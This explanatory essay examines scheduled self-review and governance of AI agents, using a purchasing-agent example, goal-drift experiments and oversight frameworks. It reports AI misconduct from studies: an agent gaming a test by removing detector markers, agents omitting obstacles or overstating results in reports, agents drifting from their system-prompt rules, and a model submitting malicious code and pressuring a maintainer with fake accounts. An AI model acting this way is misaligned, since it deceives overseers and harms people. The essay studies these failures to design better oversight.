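The Perpetual Pursuit of Reflective Goal Steering, or PPRGS, includes an explicit scheduled pause. Michael Riccardi, an independent researcher, published it in 2025 in forum posts and in *PPRGS Framework*, a code repository under the account name Infn8Loop. Riccardi assumes that nobody can specify an AI system's values perfectly. PPRGS therefore adds no values of its own and requires a model to keep questioning how it applies the values it learned in training.

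The model must follow three goals in a fixed order. The first, "wisdom" (P1), is to improve the quality of its own goal-setting. The second, "homeostasis" (P2), is to preserve diversity and a stable balance. Resources (P3) come last and must always give way to the other two. Riccardi combines them in a score called realized value:

$$R_V=(P_{1a}\times P_{1b})+P_2\pm P_3$$

Here $P_{1a}$ is efficiency, meaning how well the model is doing on its current path, and $P_{1b}$ is exploration, meaning the value it gets from trying new and uncertain directions.

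Multiplying efficiency by exploration rewards a balance between them. If both run from 0 to 1, a model with 0.9 for efficiency and 0.1 for exploration scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one with 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Adding the numbers would give 1.0 in both cases. If either number is zero, the product is zero, so a purchasing agent that only reordered from the same supplier would score zero however efficient it was.

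The formula doesn't define scales or units, a method for measuring any of the terms, or a rule for when to add $P_3$ and when to subtract it. It also doesn't enforce the order of the goals, so resources, which are supposed to come last, can decide which plan wins. For example, two plans might both score 0.5 on $P_2$. The first has a product of 0.24 and adds 0.1 for resources, for a total of 0.84. The second has a product of only 0.09 but adds 0.4 for resources, so it wins with a total of 0.99.

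A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't measure wisdom in Riccardi's sense. An agent that efficiently buys gloves nobody needs and tries several new suppliers could score well on both efficiency and exploration. The formula doesn't account for whether buying the gloves was a good goal.

PPRGS has three mechanisms for making the model reassess its choices. The "mandatory reflection point" is a scheduled pause at which the model must review its current course, for instance by checking whether it is working on the right problem or just solving the present one efficiently. A "randomness constraint" makes it try an unlikely option if it has had no recent failures. It must also keep a record of unsuccessful explorations, which Riccardi calls duds.

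The idea behind the last two is sensible, since an agent that never fails may not be trying anything new. But after a perfect month, the purchasing agent would have to take a risk, which might be fine when buying $20 of paper towels but foolish when signing a year's contract. The agent could also satisfy the rule by recording a trivial failure.

It isn't clear how scheduled the reflection point is in practice. In Infn8Loop's ready-made prompt, the instruction labelled as the reflection point is to "question your goals continuously", with no date or interval. A language model has no clock of its own, so it needs a scaffold to start a pause at a fixed time. Without one, the reflection point is a standing instruction that the model may or may not follow in a given reply.

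PPRGS therefore has some of the five features. The reflection point is scheduled, at least in the description, and the model examines goals there. It also keeps a record of failures. But the model decides what to do about its own conclusions, with no approval gate. Riccardi reports large gains in consistency, but even if they held up, they wouldn't replace an approval gate.

### The reviews that organisations already hold

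Companies reviewed their goals and rules at fixed times long before they had AI agents, and guidance on managing AI includes the same practice. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations plan periodic reviews of their risk management, decide how often to hold them, and define who is responsible for what.

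Other parts of the framework correspond to the remaining features. Under NIST's framework, regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. The organisation should determine whether the system is achieving its intended purposes and whether to go ahead with deployment, and assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system whose behaviour doesn't match its intended use. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

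The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers similar topics as requirements that a company can adopt. It has separate clauses for internal audit, management review and corrective action. According to its introduction, systems that keep learning need special attention to keep their use responsible, because their behaviour changes during use. An agent that writes its own notes and rewrites its own instructions poses much the same problem, even if its underlying model never changes.

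ISMS.online's *What Is Performance Evaluation of ISO 42001 Requirement 9*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, describes the management review as a check, at planned intervals, that a company's system for managing AI is still suitable, adequate and effective. The vendor suggests an annual review. NIST's comparison of its own framework with the final draft of ISO 42001 pairs management review with executives' responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It pairs internal audit with the use of assessors from outside the development team, so checking the work is a separate job from answering for it.

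Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, a category that includes many uses in hiring and lending. The risk management system must run throughout the AI system's life and be regularly and systematically reviewed and updated. An agent that buys gloves would not normally count as high-risk.

These reviews mostly cover how an organisation manages its AI, so they may miss the details of what one agent did. A company could confirm in its annual review that every agent has an owner and an up-to-date risk assessment without ever reading the purchasing agent's orders. But managers can also decide to withdraw the agent altogether, which an agent reviewing itself would probably rarely propose.

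### Side by side

The table compares the routine with controllers that decide when an agent should check or ask, with memory consolidation such as Dreaming, and with reviews that organisations hold.

| Feature | Scheduled reflective governance routine | Metacognitive controller | Memory consolidation between sessions | Periodic review by an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A date or interval | Usually a sign of trouble, sometimes a fixed number of steps | A developer's request or a timer | A planned interval, often a year |
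| What it examines | The agent's goals, rules, permissions and patterns of conduct | An answer, a step or a task | Stored notes and records of past sessions | AI risks and how the organisation manages them |
| Who conducts it | The agent, another model, a person or a combination | The agent's model, a second model or the scaffold | A model | Managers, auditors and independent assessors |
| What it produces | A record and proposed changes | A decision to continue, retry, check, ask or stop | A reorganised memory | Documented findings and corrective action |
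| Who may approve changes | Whoever the company has named in advance | Usually nobody, as the decision takes effect at once | The developer, or nobody if updates are automatic | Senior management |

Timing is the least important difference, because a company could run a metacognitive controller every hour or hold a full governance review of an agent's goals after a serious complaint. A fixed date is useful mainly because some problems produce no warning. If the agent is confident and its orders arrive on time, a controller that waits for doubt or failure will never start, even if the agent's conduct fits badly with what the company wants.

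The choice of what to examine matters more, because an agent may handle every order well and still have a bad pattern of orders that nobody can see in any one of them. A controller's decisions are mostly small and easy to reverse, such as sending an email before placing an order, so requiring approval for each one would defeat the purpose. Approval matters for changes to the agent's goals or permissions because they affect every later order, including those nobody will look at.

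The routine requires the kind of monitoring that metacognition provides, applied to a month of work, and the division of responsibilities found in an organisation's reviews. The review is much easier if the agent already has a good, accurate memory of its past sessions.

### A month with the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent places 60 orders in a month and spends $18,000. Its instructions are to buy what the stockroom asks for, from approved suppliers, at the lowest price. Company purchasing policy also allows suppliers without a current labour-standards certificate to stay on the approved list as a fallback, but says they should receive no more than 20% of each month's spending.

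On the 9th, supplier C quotes $14 for a toner cartridge that normally costs about $60. The controller asks the model how likely it is that the two products are the same, and the model returns 40%. The controller holds the order and has the agent email the supplier, who replies that $14 is the price of an empty cartridge for refilling. The agent buys from another supplier. Metacognition has worked as it should in this case, and the process has taken a day.

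For each of the other orders, the agent compares the prices correctly, picks the cheapest approved supplier, and is at least 90% confident in the comparison, so the controller doesn't step in.

On the 30th, the scaffold starts the monthly review. It gives a second model the order log, the agent's instructions and permissions, the purchasing policy and the stockroom's current inventory. The model adds up the spending by type of supplier and finds that $9,900, or 55% of the total, went to suppliers without a certificate. The limit is 20%, or $3,600.

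The agent's price comparisons were all correct. It always chose the lowest price, and suppliers without a certificate were often a little cheaper, so it kept choosing them. The policy limits a monthly total, but the agent's instructions didn't include tracking it, so orders that each looked sound added up to a breach.

The review also compares the orders with the inventory. The agent bought 40 boxes of gloves early in the month, and 34 are still on the shelf. No controller checked whether the company needed that many. The reviewing model can flag that the company used only six boxes, but the log doesn't show whether the stockroom staff want a reserve for the winter, so someone who works there has to answer that.

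The review produces three proposals:

1. The scaffold should keep a running total of spending with uncertified suppliers and hold any order that would take it over the limit.
2. The agent should ask the stockroom before it reorders gloves.
3. The agent's limit for a single order without human approval should rise from $500 to $1,000, because the purchasing manager has agreed to every larger order so far.

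The purchasing manager approves the first two and refuses the third, because good results at one limit are weak evidence of good results at a higher one. The record includes all three proposals, the evidence for them and the manager's reasons. At the next review, anyone can check whether the share of uncertified suppliers has fallen and whether the request for a higher limit has been resubmitted in different words.

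The company didn't need a review to enforce a policy with a number in it, because a programmer could have added the running total on the first day. Software can usually enforce a known rule sooner and with less effort than a review can. The review is more useful for finding patterns that nobody wrote a rule for. For instance, the agent might favour suppliers whose web pages are easy for it to read, which the company might not want if it knew.

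The review would have been no use for the toner. By the 30th, the empty cartridge would have been sitting in the stockroom for weeks. If a problem begins at a random time and every review detects it, the average wait is half the interval between reviews. If each review has only a probability $q$ of detecting the problem, and the reviews are $T$ days apart, the average wait is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

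The formula gives a wait of 15 days if monthly reviews always detect the problem and 45 days if they detect it half the time. Weekly reviews that also detect it half the time would cut the wait to 10.5 days, but a week has only about 15 orders, so a pattern would be harder to find and $q$ would probably be lower. The formula also assumes that the reviews are independent. A model that overlooks a pattern one month may well overlook it the next, just as small models repeated their own mistakes when they checked their mathematics.

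Suppose also that one supplier's certificate expired on the 12th, and nobody updated the approved list. The controller doesn't check certificates, and the review relies on the list, so both would miss it. The true share of uncertified spending would then be higher than 55%. The company's records wouldn't show this, so someone would have to ask the body that issued the certificate. An independent auditor might do that, but a model that reads only what the scaffold gives it can't.

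### Metacognition as the basis of self-governance

In this example, metacognition and governance look like different activities, one fast and automatic and the other slow and official. Some researchers reject the division. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, the position paper with the functional reading of metacognition, argues that a system governs itself through the same steps by which it monitors and controls its reasoning:

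$$u \xrightarrow{M,V} z \xrightarrow{\pi} a \xrightarrow{A} h_{t+1}$$

Here $u$ is an intermediate product of the system, such as a draft or a confidence score. Monitoring and evaluation ($M$ and $V$) turn it into a signal $z$. A policy $\pi$ uses the signal to choose an action $a$, and adaptation $A$ incorporates the action's consequences into the system's later state, $h_{t+1}$.

For the glove order, $u$ is the price comparison, $z$ is the judgment that 55% confidence is too low, $a$ is the email to supplier B, and $h_{t+1}$ includes a note that B's cases hold six boxes. The monthly review also fits the scheme, and in this view it is metacognition over a longer period. For the review, $u$ is the order log, $z$ is the judgment that the pattern breaks the policy, $a$ is the proposal, and $h_{t+1}$ is the agent with its new rule.

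The paper also requires the last step, the change from one state to the next, to leave a record, be open to challenge and audit, and be the responsibility of particular people. Its main example is a person whose loan application a classifier has rejected. A program might tell the applicant that earning a certain amount more would have changed the decision. This could be true of the classifier but useless to the applicant, who may be unable to earn more, or whose bank may have changed the classifier by then. A self-governing system would have to judge whether it is in a position to give this advice, and then present it, qualify it, withhold it or pass the case to someone else.

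The paper also identifies a weakness in ordinary governance. An organisation can have an ethics checklist with no criteria that apply while a system is running, or an audit process with no signal for when to step in. The purchasing policy had the same weakness, because it set a clear limit but spending was not measured until the end of the month.

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) offers philosophical support for a similar view, arguing that an AI system can be accountable for its actions if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. A commitment differs from a habit of obeying because someone can follow a rule without being committed to it, and can break a rule while still being committed to it, as long as they can recognise the mistake and respond properly to criticism.

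Looking for commitments inside a model is hard, so Fleig-Goldstein uses meta-reflection, the capacity to maintain performance by changing strategy when internal limits change, as a behavioural test of commitment. Suppose the company halves the amount of text the purchasing agent can read at once, so that the purchasing policy no longer fits alongside the quotations. A committed agent might start looking up the relevant rule before each order, while an agent that had only been following the text in front of it would start to break the policy.

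This would be useful to test, because agents often have to work with less memory or time than usual. But the test applies to any goal the tester picks. By the same reasoning, an agent that found new ways to keep prices low as its limits changed would be committed to low prices. The purchasing agent could pass both tests, and someone would still have to decide what it should do when following the policy and getting the lowest price require different suppliers.

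### Influence without control

The opposing view is that reflection can influence an agent without putting anyone in control of it. If the purchasing agent rereads the company's policy every morning and then follows it more often, the policy has influenced the agent. To show that the policy governs the agent, the company would need to be able to find out, for a given order, what evidence the agent had, which rule applied, who or what allowed the order, whether any doubt led to a referral, and when someone could have stopped it.

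None of this requires access to the model's internals. An order log, a list of who may approve what, and a way to block payment would cover most of it. The requirements can also depend on how much is at stake and how easily the company could undo a mistake. Ordinary logs would be enough for a box of pens, but a named person should be able to refuse a contract for a year's supplies.

The two views are closer than they look, because *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* also calls for records and responsible people. It can do this because it lets the self-regulating system include tools, users and whole organisations. When the purchasing manager refuses to raise the agent's limit, the larger system counts as regulating itself. Metacognition defined this broadly can be the basis of governance, but we then learn little from the claim about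 an agent that reviews itself with nobody else involved.

The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent should be able to approve changes to its own rules, and here the case for a separate authority is stronger. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one coding agent scored perfectly on a test for invented results by removing the markers that the detector relied on. An agent could do something similar in a review without bad intentions. If its target is low prices, a rule that makes it buy from more expensive suppliers will look like an obstacle, and the agent may find plausible reasons to relax the rule. NIST's preference for assessors who didn't develop the system addresses the same problem in people.

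A separate authority can still do its job badly. A manager who receives 200 proposals a month might approve them all unread, and the review would then control nothing, even though the company had complete records of it. The manager also has nothing to approve or refuse if the review misses the pattern. Good monitoring is therefore necessary for governance but not sufficient.

### A reflective agent that can refuse

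The reflective agent that Lewis and Sarkadi sketch falls between the two positions. It has more control over its own conduct than a model that only thinks about its goals, but nobody outside it has to approve its conclusions. They take the idea from Socrates, who described an inner voice that sometimes held him back from an action but never proposed one.

Their design adds a reflective layer to an ordinary learning agent, with models of the agent, of others and of wider external goals such as social norms. A governor in this layer checks each action against these models before the agent takes it. If the action is unsuitable, the governor blocks it and has the agent propose another. Because the norms are separate from the agent's learned decision-making, the governor can apply a changed norm at once, without retraining.

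They describe four tiers of reflective agent, each adding to the one before. A first-tier agent can consider what would happen if it took an action, and block the action. A second-tier agent can learn new models from experience. A third-tier agent can propose several approaches to a problem, including safe ways to withdraw from it. A fourth-tier agent can reorganise its models and so change how it reflects.

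Blocking an action is close to what a metacognitive controller does, but the decision depends on norms instead of confidence. Other parts of the design are closer to a review. In the third tier, the agent can ask itself whether it is stuck, or whether a different reward would better serve its higher-level goals. For the purchasing agent, that could mean asking whether rewarding the lowest price serves a company that also cares about working conditions. Lewis and Sarkadi expect an agent to look for alternative approaches "from time to time", but they don't set a schedule.

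If its norms included the 20% limit, such a governor could have blocked the order that first took the purchasing agent over it, instead of leaving the breach to be dealt with at the end of the month. Someone would first have to express the norm in a form the governor could apply, which is easy for a percentage but hard for a rule such as "treat suppliers fairly". Lewis and Sarkadi list this as an open research problem, made harder because people interpret the same values differently.

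The design requires no record and has no approval gate. This matters most in the higher tiers, where the agent learns and reorganises the models that its governor relies on. An agent that gradually revised its idea of what the company's norms require could loosen its own restrictions, and the governor would go on approving its actions. The design is a conceptual sketch, so no test results show how likely this is.

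One of their examples suggests that a governor might also miss discrimination. Amazon built a recruiting tool that learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender for technical jobs. Lewis and Sarkadi point out that the tool could not reflect on the social or ethical consequences of its choices, so it had no chance of stopping itself. But a governor that considered one applicant at a time could easily have found a plausible reason for each rejection. Discrimination of this kind, like the purchasing agent's preference for uncertified suppliers, is often visible only across many decisions.

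Lewis and Sarkadi write that giving machines the ability to reflect "does not nor cannot obviate human responsibility". They add that developers too often neglect to understand the people a system affects and to look for bias in its data. For the recruiting tool, that work would have included counting how many women it recommended.

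## Does regular self-review keep an agent to its goals and rules?

Regular self-review is supposed to stop goal drift, in which an agent's behavior gradually moves away from its assigned goal. Experiments show that agents do drift, although newer models resist it better than models from 2024. There is much less evidence that regular self-review would stop the drift.

### A simulated investment fund

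Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models each manage a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. The agent then traded shares for 30 simulated quarters, while news stories praised more profitable rivals and stakeholders complained by email about the fund's direction. None of these messages included an instruction to change the goal.

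The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Agents told to maximise profits, under pressure to cut emissions, scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With the goals reversed, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

Drift fell significantly for every model when the instructions also told the agent to ignore emissions and included "Remember: your one and only goal is to maximize profits". This is the experiment's closest test of a reminder, but the agents had these sentences from the start, so the result shows the benefit of clearer instructions, not of a reminder partway through.

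Clear instructions weren't enough in a harder version of the task, where the agent pursued profit until the fund met a target, then had to switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy their own earlier behaviour. Drift mostly fell when they replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. If the explanation is right, reviews should run in a fresh context, because a model reviewing itself at the end of a long transcript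 could copy its earlier behaviour.

At the end of each run of the hardest version, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini usually stated the wrong one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. For these models, a review could have caught much of the drift by comparing the agent's stated goal with its written goal.

### Newer models and inherited drift

That simple review would work less well on newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the investment test with even more explicit instructions on models including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

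The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted, and run the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. In a similar test where the goal changed, most models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Asking these models to state their goal would not have revealed this problem.

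A reviewing model also reads the agent's history, so it might come to treat the drift as normal. Menon and colleagues did not test this, because their models took over a job rather than reviewing one. The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to rank patients, most models recovered after taking over.

In another of their tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the goal in its instructions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. If a company approves a new rule after a review and adds it to a running agent's instructions without announcing it, the agent's behavior may therefore not change. Restarting the agent with a fresh context would be safer.

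### Breaking a rule that is still in the instructions

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied drift in more realistic work. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule, for example, required agents to keep payment software fast by relying on a stored login instead of checking it again. Comments in the code then argued for the opposite. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

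GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. The other two models rarely broke it. The models usually drifted towards security and privacy rather than away from them, although Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule when comments included arguments that personal data was useful for prediction.

GPT-5 mini broke the rule even though it was in the agent's system prompt throughout. A review that only shows an agent its rules again may therefore do little to help, but the researchers didn't test reminders during the run.

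The agents weren't clearly wrong, either. Some comments looked like official notices, including one that reported a critical finding by privacy auditors. A sensible employee who found such a notice would ask a manager which instruction to follow. An agent that needs approval before departing from a rule would also ask, without waiting for a review. The researchers detected violations by searching the code for particular text, which ordinary software could do after every task.

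### The tests of PPRGS

Riccardi published test results with PPRGS, the framework that tells a model to keep questioning its goals. Six models each went through ten scenarios, once with the framework and once without, making 120 sessions. The models were three versions of Claude, OpenAI's o1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. The scenarios included dividing resources between conflicting aims and keeping to a goal under pressure.

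Riccardi reports an effect size of 4.12, so average scores with and without the framework were about four standard deviations apart. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. The variance of the scores was also lower with the framework, falling from 16.2 to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a factor of 31) and from 8.2 to 3.12 for GPT-5.1 (a factor of 2.6).

The scoring explains much of this. Sessions earned points for explicitly using the framework's formula and reflection pauses, for putting wisdom above resources, and for choosing exploration even when it was less efficient. A model that had never seen the framework had no reason to mention its formula, so it would score badly however stable its goals were. It would also lose points for choosing the efficient option when that was the right choice. The test therefore shows that models follow the PPRGS instructions, which is not surprising.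 The scoring could also explain the lower variance, since scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary.

The sample also can't show stability over time. Each combination of model, condition and scenario had only one session, so nobody can separate random variation from differences between the scenarios, which got harder as the study went on. Riccardi describes a ten-week study with weekly scenarios, but also says the project took 41 days from first idea to experimental validation. Ten weekly sessions would take at least 63 days, so the "weeks" were probably labels rather than calendar weeks.

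A better test would use graders who don't know which sessions had the framework and score whether the agent kept to its assigned goal. It would also need a control prompt of similar length that just asks for careful work, and a version of PPRGS without the scheduled pause. Riccardi accepts that the models may only be imitating the framework's language, and has asked others to repeat the experiment.

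### SAHOO's drift index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tested something closer to a regular review with the power to stop an agent. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeatedly revise its answers to 189 programming, mathematics and factual questions, for up to 20 rounds. After each round, software calculated a Goal Drift Index:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,D_{\text{meaning}}+0.12\,D_{\text{words}}+0.21\,D_{\text{layout}}+0.29\,D_{\text{spread}}$$

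The first three terms measure how far an answer's meaning, vocabulary and layout have moved from the original answer. The last measures how far the overall distribution of recent answers has moved. Comparing each answer with the original rather than the previous one stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. The process stopped if the index passed 0.44. Separate checks tested for rule violations, such as made-up facts.

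Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on factual questions. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. But Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the model without the checks, so drift might have stayed just as low without them. They set the weights and threshold using only 18 tasks. They report the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, so their other figures need some caution too.

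A bigger problem is that the index measures changes in answers, which can be large while the goal stays the same. Suppose the model replaces a bare answer with a full worked solution, and the four terms come to 0.15, 0.6, 1 and 0.4. The index is then 0.455, which stops the process even though the answer improved. Conversely, the purchasing agent could move half its spending to uncertified suppliers using identically worded orders, and the index would hardly change. In the experiment, the separate checks found 170 broken rules on factual questions, more than half of them fabrications, while the average index for those questions was 0.354, well within the limit.

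### Scheduled or triggered?

No published study appears to compare scheduled reviews with event-triggered ones using equal resources. PPRGS had no event-triggered version, and SAHOO ran its checks after every round. Such a comparison would measure how much drift each kind of review found, how quickly, and how many false alarms it raised.

Triggers for self-review are getting better, which makes it more important to compare them with regular reviews. *Goal-Drift Probes* reads the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent doing simulated household tasks. It predicts three steps ahead whether the agent will fail, with an AUROC of 0.989, where 0.5 is chance. A company could hold a review whenever such a probe raised an alarm, but it would need access to the model's activations. The probe could also miss an agent that finishes every task while gradually exceeding a monthly limit.

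There is also little evidence on whether corrections last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drew on 683 papers and found few tests of what happens when an agent starts learning again after a repair. For example, a review might delete the purchasing agent's note that supplier B packs ten boxes to a case, but miss a later note, based on the first, that B is the cheapest source of gloves.

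### Six reminders

The best argument for periodic review comes from the Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026), which improves an agent's scaffold over many rounds and tests every change. One part studies records of the agent's work, another proposes changes, and a Critic assesses them. An automatic gate then rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could previously do. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, does all the work before the gate.

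In a telecom customer-service test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the system added five "reminder" rules from round 2 to round 6. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as the rules began to conflict. In round 7, the Critic pointed out that all five changes were of the same type, but approved a sixth reminder because the earlier ones had mostly worked as predicted and it had no record of regressions. Compliance then fell 14 points, to 80.7%.

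All six changes had passed the gate. *HarnessX* attributes this to how the gate measured success. The agent had two attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if either attempt worked. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of solving the task is

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

When $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance of solving the task falls only from 0.99 to 0.96. When $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the chance falls from 0.84 to 0.75, three times as much. The agent can therefore become much less reliable before its success rate drops noticeably, and the change that finally causes a noticeable drop may reduce $p$ no more than earlier changes did.

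Reviewing all the changes together could have revealed the conflicting reminders earlier. But the Critic had already detected the pattern, so another review would have helped only if it had led to a different decision. The system also recovered without a special review. By round 9, the part that plans changes had identified the problem and replaced the reminders with a different design.

It did not recover in every case. On a varied set of research questions, GPT-5.4 with a single scaffold peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and finished at 49.5%. When the system could keep several scaffolds and send each task to the most suitable one, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.4%. Both results show that testing changes one at a time can miss accumulated damage. Neither experiment tested whether a scheduled review would fix this, and in the second case using several scaffolds prevented the damage.

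### Fixing the test before the audit

An alternative is to test each change more strictly. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's developers freeze a proposed change before testing it on fresh cases. They should decide in advance what to measure, how much improvement to require, and how much loss to tolerate elsewhere. Some requirements, such as limits on permissions, are absolute. A change that passes gets a limited trial before it becomes permanent.

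Lonkar compares important abilities with a fixed reference version of the agent, not with the version just before the change. If each version may score 2 points lower than the one before, ten changes could lose 20 points. With a fixed reference, the total loss can't exceed 2 points if the measurements are right. Developers may replace the reference, but any loss they accept when they do counts towards the total.

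With the original telecoms agent as the reference and a tolerance of 5 points, this rule would have rejected the sixth reminder, because 80.7% is 8.8 points below the original 89.5%. It would have allowed the earlier drop from 100% to 94.7%, because 94.7% was still above the original score. It would have caught that drop only if someone had made the round 4 version the new reference.

The rule also needs a lot of data. Developers accept an improvement only if a cautious estimate of it is large enough:

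$$L=\bar d-\bar w-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}-\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}$$

$\bar d$ is the average improvement according to the usual grader, on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 1. The correction $\bar w$ is how much that grader overrates the change compared with a more trusted method. The last two terms allow for chance in the $n$ test cases and the $m$ cases used to check the grader, and $e$ is the permitted risk of error for each of these terms.

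Suppose the company tests one improvement and one protected ability, with a 5% overall risk of error. For the first proposed change, $e$ is about 0.0076. If the company used a month's 60 orders for $n$ and another 60 for $m$, the last two terms would be about 0.40 and 0.81. Their sum exceeds 1, so even a perfect change would fail unless the usual grader was much stricter than the trusted one. With 5,000 cases of each kind, the two terms would add up to 0.13. To get that many cases, the company would need to replay old orders or invent realistic ones.

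Lonkar tested the rule only in a simulation, with no real agent. When the usual grader overrated changes by 0.25, the version without the correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the corrected version accepted none. With 5,000 cases of each kind, the corrected version also missed about a third of the good changes, but with 20,000 of each it accepted them all.

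Unlike a fixed test, an open-ended monthly review can look for patterns that nobody thought to test for, but the more patterns it checks, the more likely it is to find one by chance. If it checks 20 unrelated patterns and each has a 5% chance of looking alarming by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The company could treat such a finding as a hypothesis, decide what would confirm it, and check the next month's orders. It wouldn't need to do this for a breach of the 20% limit on uncertified suppliers, because it can confirm the breach by adding up the spending.

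### What a weekly review can miss

Weekly reviews that each have a 50% chance of catching drift should find it after 10.5 days on average, but only if their misses are independent. A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spot may miss the same problem every week.

Suppose the reviewer can never detect 20% of problems and has a 62.5% chance of catching each of the others at any one review. The first review still catches half of all problems, so the company would see no difference at first. After eight reviews, 20% of problems would remain undetected, compared with 0.4% if each review had an independent 50% chance of catching any given problem.

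The blind spot might even make the company's records look better. The problems the reviewer does catch take 7.7 days on average, less than the expected 10.5. A manager who looked only at those cases could conclude that the reviews were working unusually well.

Holding reviews twice a week would halve the 7.7 days but wouldn't help with the other 20% of problems, which the weekly reviewer can't catch. A different reviewer would help more. If a monthly outside audit had a 50% chance of catching each of those problems, they would last 45 days on average instead of indefinitely. The auditor could be a different model or a person, but should have some information that the usual reviewer lacks, such as certificates obtained directly from the issuing body.

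### Reports that leave things out

If the purchasing agent writes its own monthly report, the review depends on what the agent includes. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent could therefore behave better than its predecessor and still give a reviewer a less complete account of its work.

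Agents can also exaggerate in their reports. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

A review can avoid much of this problem by using records that the agent didn't write, such as payment data and the stockroom's inventory. Better instructions also help. OpenAI found that adding some to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The purchasing agent could be required to list, in a section of its report, the files it couldn't open and the checks it didn't finish, and the scaffold could compare that list with its own error log.

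Records are less useful for finding out why the agent did something. A payment log shows which supplier it chose, but not whether it considered the alternatives. Self-reports can provide clues, but the reviewer should check them against the agent's behavior.

### Judgments that don't change what the agent does

A model may also judge an action correctly in a review and then do the opposite during a task. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off for the test. The institute found no resulting harm.

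The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce how often it attacked. When the researchers asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. If asked in a monthly review, the model could therefore have said that such attacks were unacceptable and still have carried them out. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

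The best response is to enforce the outcome of a review with something other than the model's own judgment. If the purchasing manager approves a limit on uncertified suppliers, the payment software can block orders that exceed it, whether or not the agent agrees with the rule. This works well for actions that software can recognise, but unfair pressure on a supplier is harder to block because it may look much like ordinary negotiation.

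Serious or irreversible actions have to be blocked in advance, because a monthly review would find malicious code only after the agent had submitted it. The review can then check whether the block is working.

### Reflection that changes an agent's goals, or protects them

Reviewing goals also carries a risk, because an agent that examines its goals may decide to change them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls an agent's alignment reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when given the chance to modify itself. An agent could behave well for years only because it had never examined a goal it would reject on reflection.

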